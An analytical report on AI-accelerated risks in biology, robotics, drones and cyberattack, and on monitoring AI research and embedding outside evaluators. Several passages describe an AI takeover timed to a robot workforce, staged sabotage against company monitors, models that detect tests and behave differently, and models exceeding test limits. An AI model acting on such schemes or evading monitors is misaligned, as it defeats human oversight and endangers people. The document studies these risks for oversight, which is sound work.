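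Automated laboratories could make a low success rate less of a problem. Adaptyv Bio, a company that sells laboratory testing of designed proteins, describes a loop in which a general AI model plans a series of experiments, specialised models propose thousands of molecules, robots make and measure them, and the results go back to the general model. Robots can work all night and handle many samples at once. If a person can test 10 designs in a round and a robot can test 1,000, a project whose designs succeed one time in 500 needs about 50 rounds by hand and perhaps one or two with the robot. Each round takes as long as before, because the cells grow no faster, but the whole project could be far shorter. Automation seems the most important of the changes that might shorten the physical delay.

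AI doesn't yet run such laboratories unaided. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Anthropic has opened its own biology laboratory, partly to study whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human involvement. In September 2026 human scientists still carried out all the laboratory's experiments. Turner reports that the company Sequitur Research has tested for OpenAI how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can run by itself. The test used only three harmless organisms and was done only in simulation, where samples don't become contaminated unless someone programs that in.

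Customers who lack skill and equipment can also send a design to a contract laboratory and get back a measurement in a few weeks, instead of training for years. This cuts the delay considerably for legitimate research, but it also exposes the work to strangers, and a supplier that screens its DNA orders may refuse to fill one. Someone with a dangerous project therefore faces a risk of discovery that cyberattackers don't face when they rent a server.

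### Who found the enzyme?

The most disputed claim about AI in biology concerns how much Claude contributed to a discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists had given Claude five examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA and asked for interesting new ones. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for enzymes of this type and picked out 20 for a closer look. Anthropic says this would take an expert weeks or months. One agent found short, repeating pieces of DNA next to an unusual gene, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

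Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper with Claude. His group had also told Claude about its analysis of a 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents later used as evidence. Mestre can't prove that Claude drew on his work, but he worries that Anthropic trained later models on it. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

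Outsiders can't settle this, partly because Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts. A model could also have learned about the enzymes Mestre had found from a patent application, without any misuse of private conversations. A company filed an application covering them in 2023, and applications normally become public after 18 months. However, the application may not mention the repeating DNA, which Anthropic considers Claude's key contribution.

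Whether Claude found the system independently affects how much we can infer from the 21 hours. If it did, AI compressed weeks or months of searching into less than a day. If it had absorbed Mestre's results, the total should include some of his four years. The dispute matters less for the overall delay, because the agents only did the searching in either case. Nobody has established what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary and noted that they do not demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Finding out whether the system can edit genes will take more laboratory work.

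### The sceptics' case

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that AI will soon cause a biological catastrophe. Laboratory work depends on practical skill that text conveys badly, and more than nine in ten beginners in the trial failed the main test, whether or not they had AI. Biology is also unpredictable, and a change that looks good on a computer often weakens the organism in some other way. An attacker could not safely test how a new disease would spread among people, and without that feedback, their AI can't learn by trial and error as it does with code.

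Few people want to start an epidemic. Releasing a contagious disease doesn't bring the money or secrets that most hackers want, and the disease may well spread back to the country that released it.

The argument from skill is the most convincing of these, but it applies only to beginners. The scientists in Anthropic's cases already have the skill, and robots or contract laboratories may eventually supply it to others. Biology's unpredictability makes a deliberate weapon harder to build, but it also makes accidents more dangerous, because even a well-meaning researcher can't be sure what a modified virus will do if it escapes. If AI helps legitimate laboratories plan more experiments with modified viruses, there will be more chances for one to escape.

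States have wanted biological weapons before. The Soviet Union's secret programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Even a few willing groups are enough if AI makes each one more likely to succeed. Suppose 200 groups want such a weapon, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making one in any year. The expected wait for the first success is five years. If AI multiplies each group's chance by 1.4, the wait falls to about three and a half years. If it multiplies the chance by five, the wait falls to one year. These numbers are invented, and the real chances may be far lower, but an uplift that hardly matters for one beginner can matter a lot across everyone who might try.

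The sceptics are probably right that a beginner with a chatbot won't be the first to cause a catastrophe in any domain. Their argument is weaker for state laboratories and accidents, and neither the trial nor the companies' tests measure those risks well.

### Later, but larger

Cyberattacks would probably cause catastrophic financial losses before biology does, but of the two, biology is more likely to be the first to kill a million people. The damage a hacker can do is limited by the number of systems that share a weakness, and engineers can disconnect or rebuild damaged computers. A contagious pathogen copies itself in each person it infects. Suppose 100 people catch a new disease, and each infected person infects two others within five days. After 50 days there are about 100,000 new cases in each five-day period, and after 100 days there are about 100 million. Real epidemics slow down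 sooner as people become immune or avoid one another, but that can happen after an enormous number of infections. Toxins don't spread from person to person, so the harm they do is limited by the amount someone makes and releases. The toxin work in Anthropic's last two cases therefore has a much smaller worst case than the virus work.

Defences against a new disease also take a long time to develop and distribute. The response to Covid-19 is the best example so far of a fast one. Chinese scientists made the virus's genome public on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days and gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, nearly eleven months after the genome was published. By then about 1.5 million people had died, according to official counts, and most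 of the world waited many more months for a dose.

Designing a vaccine took only days in 2020, so an AI system that could do it instantly would have saved less than a week. The companies spent the rest of the time making doses, watching volunteers for side effects and waiting for enough of them to catch the disease to show that the vaccine worked. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the time from genome to vaccine to 100 days. The disease in the example above would still reach 100 million new cases every five days within that time if nothing else slowed it.

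Until there is a vaccine, the outcome depends on how much people can reduce transmission. If early detection, isolation and masks cut the average number of people each case infects from 2 to 1.1, the same 100 cases grow to only about 670 per five-day period after 100 days. These measures work against a new disease without a laboratory breakthrough, but they depend on governments noticing the outbreak early and on people cooperating for months.

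AI can help with some of the work of developing medicines and vaccines. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab partly to speed up their discovery, with £100 million of government money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Better predictions could help researchers avoid some candidates that would fail, and work done before an outbreak could shorten the response to it. But vaccine makers have to prove that a product is safe for healthy people and then produce billions of doses. An attacker has to do neither, so once a disease is spreading, the slow pace of biological work hinders defenders more than attackers.

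## How long would robotics and manufacturing take?

Cells take days to grow, but factories take months to build and power stations often take years. A robot workforce big enough to cause a catastrophe is therefore unlikely before the 2030s. Armed drones could do harm much sooner, because armies already own many of them and new software can make existing drones more dangerous.

### The chip and factory loops

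Besides the software loop, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two slower loops that need new machines. In one, AI designs better chips, which run more AI for the next round of design. In the other, AI and robots build more chip plants, along with the machines and power stations that supply them.

The chip-design loop is the faster of the two because a company can send a new design to an existing plant. Even so, a batch of advanced chips takes about three months to produce, and a design mistake can mean making another batch. AI already helps with small parts of chip design, as AlphaEvolve did at Google. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) reports that computing power per dollar has improved only about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. That is a doubling every 20 months, compared with every 4.5 months for training efficiency.

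Chip supply has grown faster than that because investment in computing hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. World output of AI chips doubles roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Human workers and investors' money account for most of this growth, so it doesn't show that the factory loop has started to run by itself.

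*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the factory loop could run if AI and robots did all the work. Binder starts with US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself.

A simpler case shows the idea. Suppose $100 million worth of machines can replace their own worn-out parts and also make new machines at a rate of $80 million a year. If the new machines go straight to work, the stock grows continuously at a rate of 0.8 a year, and

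doubling time = 0.69 ÷ growth rate,

which is about ten months. If the owners reinvest only half of the new output, doubling takes about 21 months.

Binder's rate for a real economy with hard-worked factories is almost the same, 0.788 a year. He concludes that a fully automated economy could double its physical output in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Giving up fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months, partly by allowing for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought had also estimated a doubling time of about a year, as Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*.

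These estimates assume that AI can already do any job a person can do remotely and could also operate robots. Binder prices a robot at $30,000, which it would earn back in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. The estimates leave out new technology, which could speed up growth further.

The annual doubling also applies only to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry and robots. If growth starts from today's economy, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again.

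Readers of Binder's first post argued that advanced chip plants could be a bottleneck because they are complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but acknowledged that he had not studied the problem in detail. A person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected more broadly that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, since the calculation assumes that capable robots already exist.

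### What robots can do in 2026

Today's robots are far from capable enough. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten control programs on real robot arms, using 18 tasks such as stacking bowls, hanging mugs and plugging in a charger. The researchers had trained each program for these tasks beforehand. The best one, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8 per cent of its 180 attempts. It stacked the bowls six times out of ten but never plugged in the charger.

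Human experts steering the same arms by remote control succeeded every time, so the arms were capable of all 18 tasks and the failures came from the programs controlling them. This supports Binder's view that hardware is not the main obstacle to robot skill, and it means that better AI could improve some existing robots quickly.

Robots do even worse in unfamiliar conditions. In the simulated tasks of *X2Real* (2026), a model built by the benchmark's own developers succeeded 53.9 per cent of the time in familiar conditions and 34.3 per cent in unfamiliar ones. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports that an older method's success rate on real hardware fell from 18 to 8 per cent, but with only 40 to 50 attempts in each condition, chance could explain the difference. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a new camera angle or starting position usually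 harms performance more than new lighting or a new background. A factory can fix its cameras in place and lay out parts the same way each time, which is much harder on a building site.

Most tests count single attempts from a carefully arranged start, so they don't show how long a robot can work alone. *Habilis-β* (2026), from Tommoro Robotics, reports a one-hour test of a humanoid robot doing warehouse work. With Tommoro's model, the robot ran for an average of 137 seconds before a person had to step in, compared with 46 seconds with the π0.5 model. Tommoro designed and ran the test, which may have favoured its model.

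Even the better result means about 26 interruptions an hour. If each took half a minute to fix, four such robots would take up nearly all of one person's time. Reliability matters even more in long jobs. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a procedure with 50 independent steps. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the whole procedure succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. To reach 90 per cent overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time.

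The number of robots is growing, but few are general-purpose workers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimated output for five types of robot.

| Type | Estimated 2025 output | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
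| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The number of humanoid robots has grown impressively, but from almost nothing. Most buyers want them for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

### From training data to power stations

The first physical delay is collecting training data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable store of robot movements, so people have to steer robots while a computer records the movements. Tommoro used about ten hours of such recordings for its warehouse job, in addition to a larger collection of unstructured practice. At ten hours a job, 50 robots could record 1,000 jobs in 25 eight-hour days. That is a short delay, but the recordings would cover only the jobs and mishaps someone had thought to include.

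Testing takes longer because serious failures are rare. A factory would need about 30,000 hours of work without a serious accident to be 95 per cent confident that a robot causes fewer than one in 10,000 hours. That would take one robot nearly three and a half years running continuously, or 100 robots just under two weeks. A company can therefore test much faster with more robots, but it has to build them first. A major change to the software could mean starting the test again.

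The scarcest parts for humanoid robots are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that current world output could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers. Suppliers can expand, since reducers are far easier to make than advanced chips. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. However, an American car plant can switch to new products in six to ten months.

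Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million a year is plausible. They assume that people run the expansion, and they leave out any help from robots in building more robots. Ten million robots working nonstop at human speed would do the work of about 44 million full-time workers, or roughly 1 per cent of the world's workforce.

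Chip plants and power supply take longest. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Some robots can use older chips, which are easier to make, but a large AI workforce would also need advanced ones. Companies can build chip plants, robot factories and power stations at the same time, so the slowest of these determines the total time. On Binder's figures, that could well be electricity.

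### Could simulation and shared software speed this up?

Software might shorten the first two delays considerably. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once without breaking anything. *Colosseum V2* (2026) reports that trends in its simulated tests matched how well the same programs coped with changed conditions on real hardware.

Makers can also send new software to every machine they have sold. In December 2023, Tesla remotely updated the driver-assistance system on about 2 million cars in the United States. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. If a much better control program appeared, factories might be able to use it on some of these robots within weeks, although many of the robots would first need cameras or new grippers.

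The evidence for simulation is mixed. Chen and colleagues point out that simulation can't fully capture contact between objects, faulty movements or noisy sensors. Their results suggest that success in simulation poorly predicts success on real hardware. A program called InternVLA-A1 ranked 17th of 30 in simulation, with 1.1 per cent success, but second of ten on real arms, with 7.2 per cent. X-VLA did better in simulation, at 6.5 per cent, but worse on real arms, at 3.3 per cent. The real tasks differed from the simulated ones, which may explain part of the reversal.

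More data from a fleet may not make robots reliable either. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) draws this lesson from self-driving cars, where handling rare events has required much more than larger datasets. *Physical AI* describes how failures can also rise across a fleet after a software release, and recommends tracking results by software version so that engineers can isolate the affected machines.

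Simulation and software updates will probably speed up robotics most in factories, where the surroundings change little. A mass robot workforce would also need gears and power stations, which simulation and updates can't supply, so they won't make it arrive much sooner. They could make a smaller accident happen sooner, though. If a faulty update to 2 million cars killed one person for every 20,000 cars before the maker withdrew it, 100 people would die, twice the number in California's definition of a catastrophe.

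### Harm from a robot workforce

The main danger from a robot workforce is the power it would give to whoever controls it. Binder argues that a country with automated factories could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon. If production doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the output. Governments that no longer needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers would also have less reason to listen to them.

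A robot workforce could also remove an obstacle to an AI takeover. An AI system that wiped out humanity today would soon lose its electricity and spare parts, because people run the power stations and chip plants. With enough robots, it could do without human workers. Such a system therefore has a reason to wait for robots, but it might be able to act sooner by forcing or paying people to keep working.

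Both dangers require millions of capable machines and the industry to maintain them. Robotics would be the last of the five domains to cause this kind of harm, probably years after the first catastrophic cyberattack and after AI could substantially help a well-equipped laboratory make a biological weapon. This order would change only if the other domains proved much safer than they look, or if an AI system delayed its attack until the robots were ready.

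### Harm from armed drones

Ukraine and Russia have both deployed drones that use an onboard camera and image recognition to lock onto a target, according to a November 2025 Reuters report cited in Lee's *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (2026). A person can choose the target, and the drone can then finish the attack even if jamming cuts its radio link.

There is less public evidence of drones choosing their own targets. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used weapons, such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, that were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any had selected and killed a person by itself. But the difference between following a chosen target and choosing one is largely software, so an army could give drones it already owns the ability to choose targets.

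Frontier models can help write software for attack drones. Lee reports that Anthropic caught developers in Russia using Claude to build software for a coordinated swarm of them. The developers had loaded the software onto real hardware for simulations. Anthropic banned the accounts, and Lee mentions no use in combat. This is the clearest documented link between frontier AI and existing weapons.

Drone software also suits fast research better than most robotics does. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists drone swarms among the new destructive technologies and predicts that AI will speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough. A drone touches only air until it strikes, so programmers can simulate its flight more easily than they can simulate a robot hand plugging in a charger.

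Attackers may be able to improve their drones with a software update, but defenders may need much longer to respond. Jamming the radio link stops many remotely piloted drones, but not one that can navigate and find targets on its own. Guns, nets and interceptor drones still work, but defenders have to manufacture them and place them near every site that needs protection.

Human-controlled drones have already done large-scale damage. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian airbases with 117 small drones it had smuggled into the country. Ukraine put the damage at about $7 billion, though American officials thought it had hit about half as many aircraft as it claimed. Even half that sum would exceed California's $1 billion threshold.

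Robotic weapons would still have to be mass-produced to kill people on the largest scale. Suppose one autonomous drone in ten kills one person. Killing 50 people would take 500 drones, which an army or a well-funded armed group could obtain. Killing a million would take 10 million drones, which is more than seven months of the world's drone output in 2025, and most of the drones made that year were not weapons. The attacker would also have to arm the drones and get them within range, whereas a virus spreads without any of this effort.

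Armed drones are therefore among the first domains to expect harm from if the threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion, and could well cross it before biology does. They might be the first to kill 50 people in one incident, since none of the AI-assisted cyberattacks of 2026 is known to have killed anyone. If the threshold is a million deaths, they come well after biology. Drones already kill many people in war, so it would be hard to tell how much AI-accelerated research contributed to any particular attack.

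The law on how much autonomy weapons may have is unsettled. The United States and Britain require appropriate human oversight of autonomous weapons. In August 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on countries to start negotiating binding international rules. Compliance would be hard to verify by inspecting drones, because a software update alone can make a legal drone illegal.

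## What should be monitored in each domain?

Inspecting the product reveals little in other cases besides drones. Monitors need both signs at the source that AI research is speeding up and signs at the point of harm that a particular domain is becoming dangerous.

Suppose a company's research becomes three times as fast in April, its next model is ready in July, and criminals first misuse that model in October. Anyone with access to the company's research records could have seen the speed-up in April, while a hospital's security team would notice nothing until October. But nobody could have told from the records that hospitals would be the target. The records might also have caused a false alarm, since a speed-up in narrow capabilities could leave biology and robotics almost unchanged.

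Harm can also increase without any increase in research. For example, a free attack program such as ARTEX can spread among criminals without any change at the AI companies, and monitors would learn of it only from victims' reports.

### Measures of the research loop

The 22-author paper by Chan and colleagues recommends that governments require companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated, how fast their AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed a more detailed set of 14 metrics, with notes on how each could mislead. Alan Chan worked on both papers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the figures missing from their acceleration test, including the share of technical advances that AI produces.

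**Share of research automated.** Anthropic publishes an index of this, but any such figure depends on what the company counts. If AI leads 26 of a company's 100 types of research task, and those 26 take up 5 per cent of staff hours, the company could truthfully report either 26 per cent or 5 per cent. Staff surveys can also miss automated tasks, because researchers may stop mentioning them once they no longer think of them as part of their job.

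Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest using software to record how researchers spend their time. A shift from writing code to reviewing code written by AI would be strong evidence of automation. The number of researchers is a weaker sign, since companies may hire more people while AI still needs human direction. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) also proposes a new way to track automation, because forecasters now extrapolate trends in what is easy to measure rather than in how close AI is to doing AI research.

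Cunningham and colleagues found no data on **spending on AI researchers**. OpenAI reported 100-fold growth in one spending share of this kind but did not give the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

Even the level could mislead, because computing gets cheaper relative to wages. If a company runs twice as many AI researchers at half the price each, its spending on them stays the same, and if its wage bill grows meanwhile, the reported share falls even though automation has increased. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would help show whether a shortage of chips is slowing the loop.

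**Rate of algorithmic progress.** The usual measure is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. Outsiders can only estimate it roughly, since companies have disclosed little about training runs since 2024. It also doesn't show whether the best score is rising. Reaching 50 per cent on a benchmark could need less computing power every year while the best score stays at 75 per cent.

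In November 2026 OpenAI published a related measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies compare how well their models predict text before the later training that turns them into products. If *p* is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gives to the token that actually comes next, then

log-perplexity = −ln *p*.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (lower is better), and a model that scored about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. If the scores use natural logarithms, they correspond to probabilities of roughly 37 and 47 per cent.

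The measure is useful but incomplete. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training. A company could therefore report a flat score during rapid progress. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens differently, and only OpenAI has published any scores.

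A falling score also does not show that AI caused the improvement. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes its steep gains in 2026 mainly to long-term investment and only partly to automation, whereas METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

**High-stakes decisions.** Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose surveying staff each time a company launches a large training run, divides computing power among teams or releases a model. The survey would ask whether AI proposed the options, whether people adopted its recommendation with little change, and what checks they made. No company appears to publish anything like this. If a manager approves 50 AI recommendations a day without changing any, the company can still truthfully say that a person made every decision. The survey would reveal this pattern if staff answered honestly.

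The closest public evidence is about AI's research ability rather than its use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

These measures work best together, because more AI in important decisions would be much more worrying if defects in AI's work were also rising. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies could give governments the sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. Totals protect trade secrets but can hide the most important case, in which one company automates much faster than the rest. If one of five equal companies goes from 20 to 70 per cent automated and the others stay at 20, the average rises only to 30. For now, outsiders depend almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases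 of information from companies", according to CSET, the policy group behind the workshop of Toner and colleagues.

### Signs of danger in each domain

Two signs for each domain would cover most of the routes to harm described so far.

| Domain | First sign | Second sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' own systems | Incidents per million agent runs | Time from an agent's first unauthorised act to its discovery |
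| Cyberattack | AI's success against networks with active defenders | Time until the slowest tenth of organisations install a repair |
| Finance | Number of major firms that rely on the same supplier | Correlation between firms' trades on bad days |
| Biology | Success rates in controlled laboratory trials | Unusual DNA orders |
| Robotics | Working time between human interventions | Output of robots and their scarcest parts |

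For **AI companies' own systems**, monitoring should record the details of each incident as well as the total number. A company that doubles the share of activity it monitors may find twice as many incidents even if nothing else has changed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want each report to cover what the AI system attempted, in what setting, how staff found out, how severe the incident was, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

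They also propose telling a model to attempt sabotage in a copy of the company's research environment and counting how often the monitors catch it. Each measure could be used to correct the other. If monitors catch 60 of 100 staged attempts and 12 real ones, there were probably about 20 real attempts, or more if real attempts are harder to spot than staged ones.

Outside testers can also report incidents. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Near misses are also worth reporting, because the message board that preceded the Hugging Face attack did little visible harm when it first appeared.

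For **cyberattack**, the measures to monitor are test results, which indicate what attackers could do, and the time organisations take to install security fixes, which is how long attackers would have to act. The average installation time can hide the organisations in most danger. If nine water companies install a fix in two weeks and the tenth takes a year, the average is only about seven weeks.

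In **finance**, regulators can already ask banks which suppliers they depend on. Correlated trading is harder to see but can matter a great deal. Suppose 50 funds each have daily net orders that vary by a typical amount *σ*, and the correlation between any two funds is *ρ*, where 0 means they trade independently and 1 means they move together. Their combined orders then typically vary by

*σ* × √(50 × (1 + 49*ρ*)).

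That is about 7*σ* when *ρ* is 0 and about 23*σ* when *ρ* is 0.2, so the market would have to absorb more than three times as much. Regulators should calculate the correlation separately for days when prices fall, because a shared model could make funds act alike only on those days.

In **biology**, laboratory trials provide the best evidence of uplift. But a trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as in the 2025 trial, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent. Nobody will run a trial that large for every new model, so cheaper tests of single steps will also be needed. Trials should also include trained biologists, since beginners are probably not the greatest danger.

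Screening DNA orders can reveal dangerous projects, but most alarms will be false. Suppose suppliers receive 100,000 orders a month, ten of them dangerous. If screening catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, staff must clear about 1,000 false alarms to find nine real cases. A rise in confirmed cases would therefore be a better sign of growing danger than a rise in alarms.

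In **robotics**, a robot that works a whole shift without help would be a stronger warning sign than a higher score on a short task. The output of precision reducers, the gearboxes used in robot joints, is also worth tracking because it limits how many humanoids can be built. Neither indicator would show advances in armed drones, which may require only new software. Investigators would have to examine captured drones to learn whether they can choose their own targets.

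### How often should the tests happen?

The faster a capability grows, the more growth can go unmeasured between tests. A capability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. At AISI's cyber doubling time of 4.7 months, capability grows about 1.6-fold between quarterly tests and about 5.9-fold between yearly ones.

Suppose a model can complete four-hour cyber tasks in January, and a government wants to act when models reach eight hours. On this trend, they would reach that level in late May. Quarterly tests would show it at the start of July, about five weeks late. A yearly test would show it the following January, more than seven months late, when models could complete tasks of over 23 hours.

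Responding takes time too, so the alarm has to go off well below the dangerous level. In the worst case, a capability passes the alarm level just after a test. It then keeps growing until the next test, *t* months later, and through the *r* months of the response. To finish in time,

alarm level = dangerous level ÷ 2^((*t* + *r*)/*d*).

With quarterly tests and a response that takes six months, the alarm level should be about a quarter of the dangerous level. With yearly tests, it should be about a fourteenth, which would cause many more false alarms.

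Signs that research is speeding up are useful because they can show that the doubling time, *d*, is about to change. If faster research halved the cyber doubling time, quarterly tests would need the same fourteenfold margin that yearly tests need now. A government that saw research speeding up could move to monthly tests before the effect appeared in the cyber results.

Companies should test on a regular schedule and also whenever a large training run produces a new model, before staff use it widely, because capabilities can increase suddenly, as they did on AISI's hardened network. Robotics needs fewer tests because a robot workforce requires factories that take months or years to build.

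### What tests can miss

A test can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score. A model that passes 20 out of 20 tasks can probably pass at least 86 per cent of similar ones (at 95 per cent confidence), but the result doesn't show how much harder a task it could manage. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber tests by early 2026. Saturated tests are slow to replace. AISI spent five months on its hardened network, slightly longer than one doubling time, and two models have already saturated it.

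Scores near the ceiling also depend more on judgement. When METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how its staff treated particular runs.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, which could make tests for misbehaviour too reassuring. Pachocki expects the problem to get worse. One check is to compare how often a model breaks rules in tests and in real tasks of the same kind. If it does so in one test in 10,000 but one real task in 1,000, the tests understate how often it breaks rules. Only the company has the records of real work, so it would have to share them for others to make this comparison.

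Outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists. The figures OpenAI published in November included an unreleased model that was ahead of GPT-6.2. If a company uses a model internally for 4.7 months before release, and capability doubles in that time, people who test only public models see about half of what the best model can do. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use.

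### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They could see internal models, training records and incidents that ordinary testers never see. METR, by contrast, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with remote access to the model and its written reasoning, and with OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

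In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed people, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

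Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic funds the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Their argument is sound, because a harsh report could cost Accenture its other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract.

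The arrangement with METR is stronger. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can object to redactions in public. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need approval to publish.

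METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled shows the value of such access, even though redactions removed much of the evidence. But six people can't check everything, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic's search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. If six people each read one transcript a minute for 250 eight-hour days, they would get through 720,000, or 0.15 per cent. A fault that appeared in 48 of the 481 million transcripts would have only about a 7 per cent chance of turning up in a random sample of that size. The evaluators therefore have to rely on AI tools to search the transcripts, or on staff to tell them where to look.

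OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the agreements at length. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Transluce will spend six weeks studying the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

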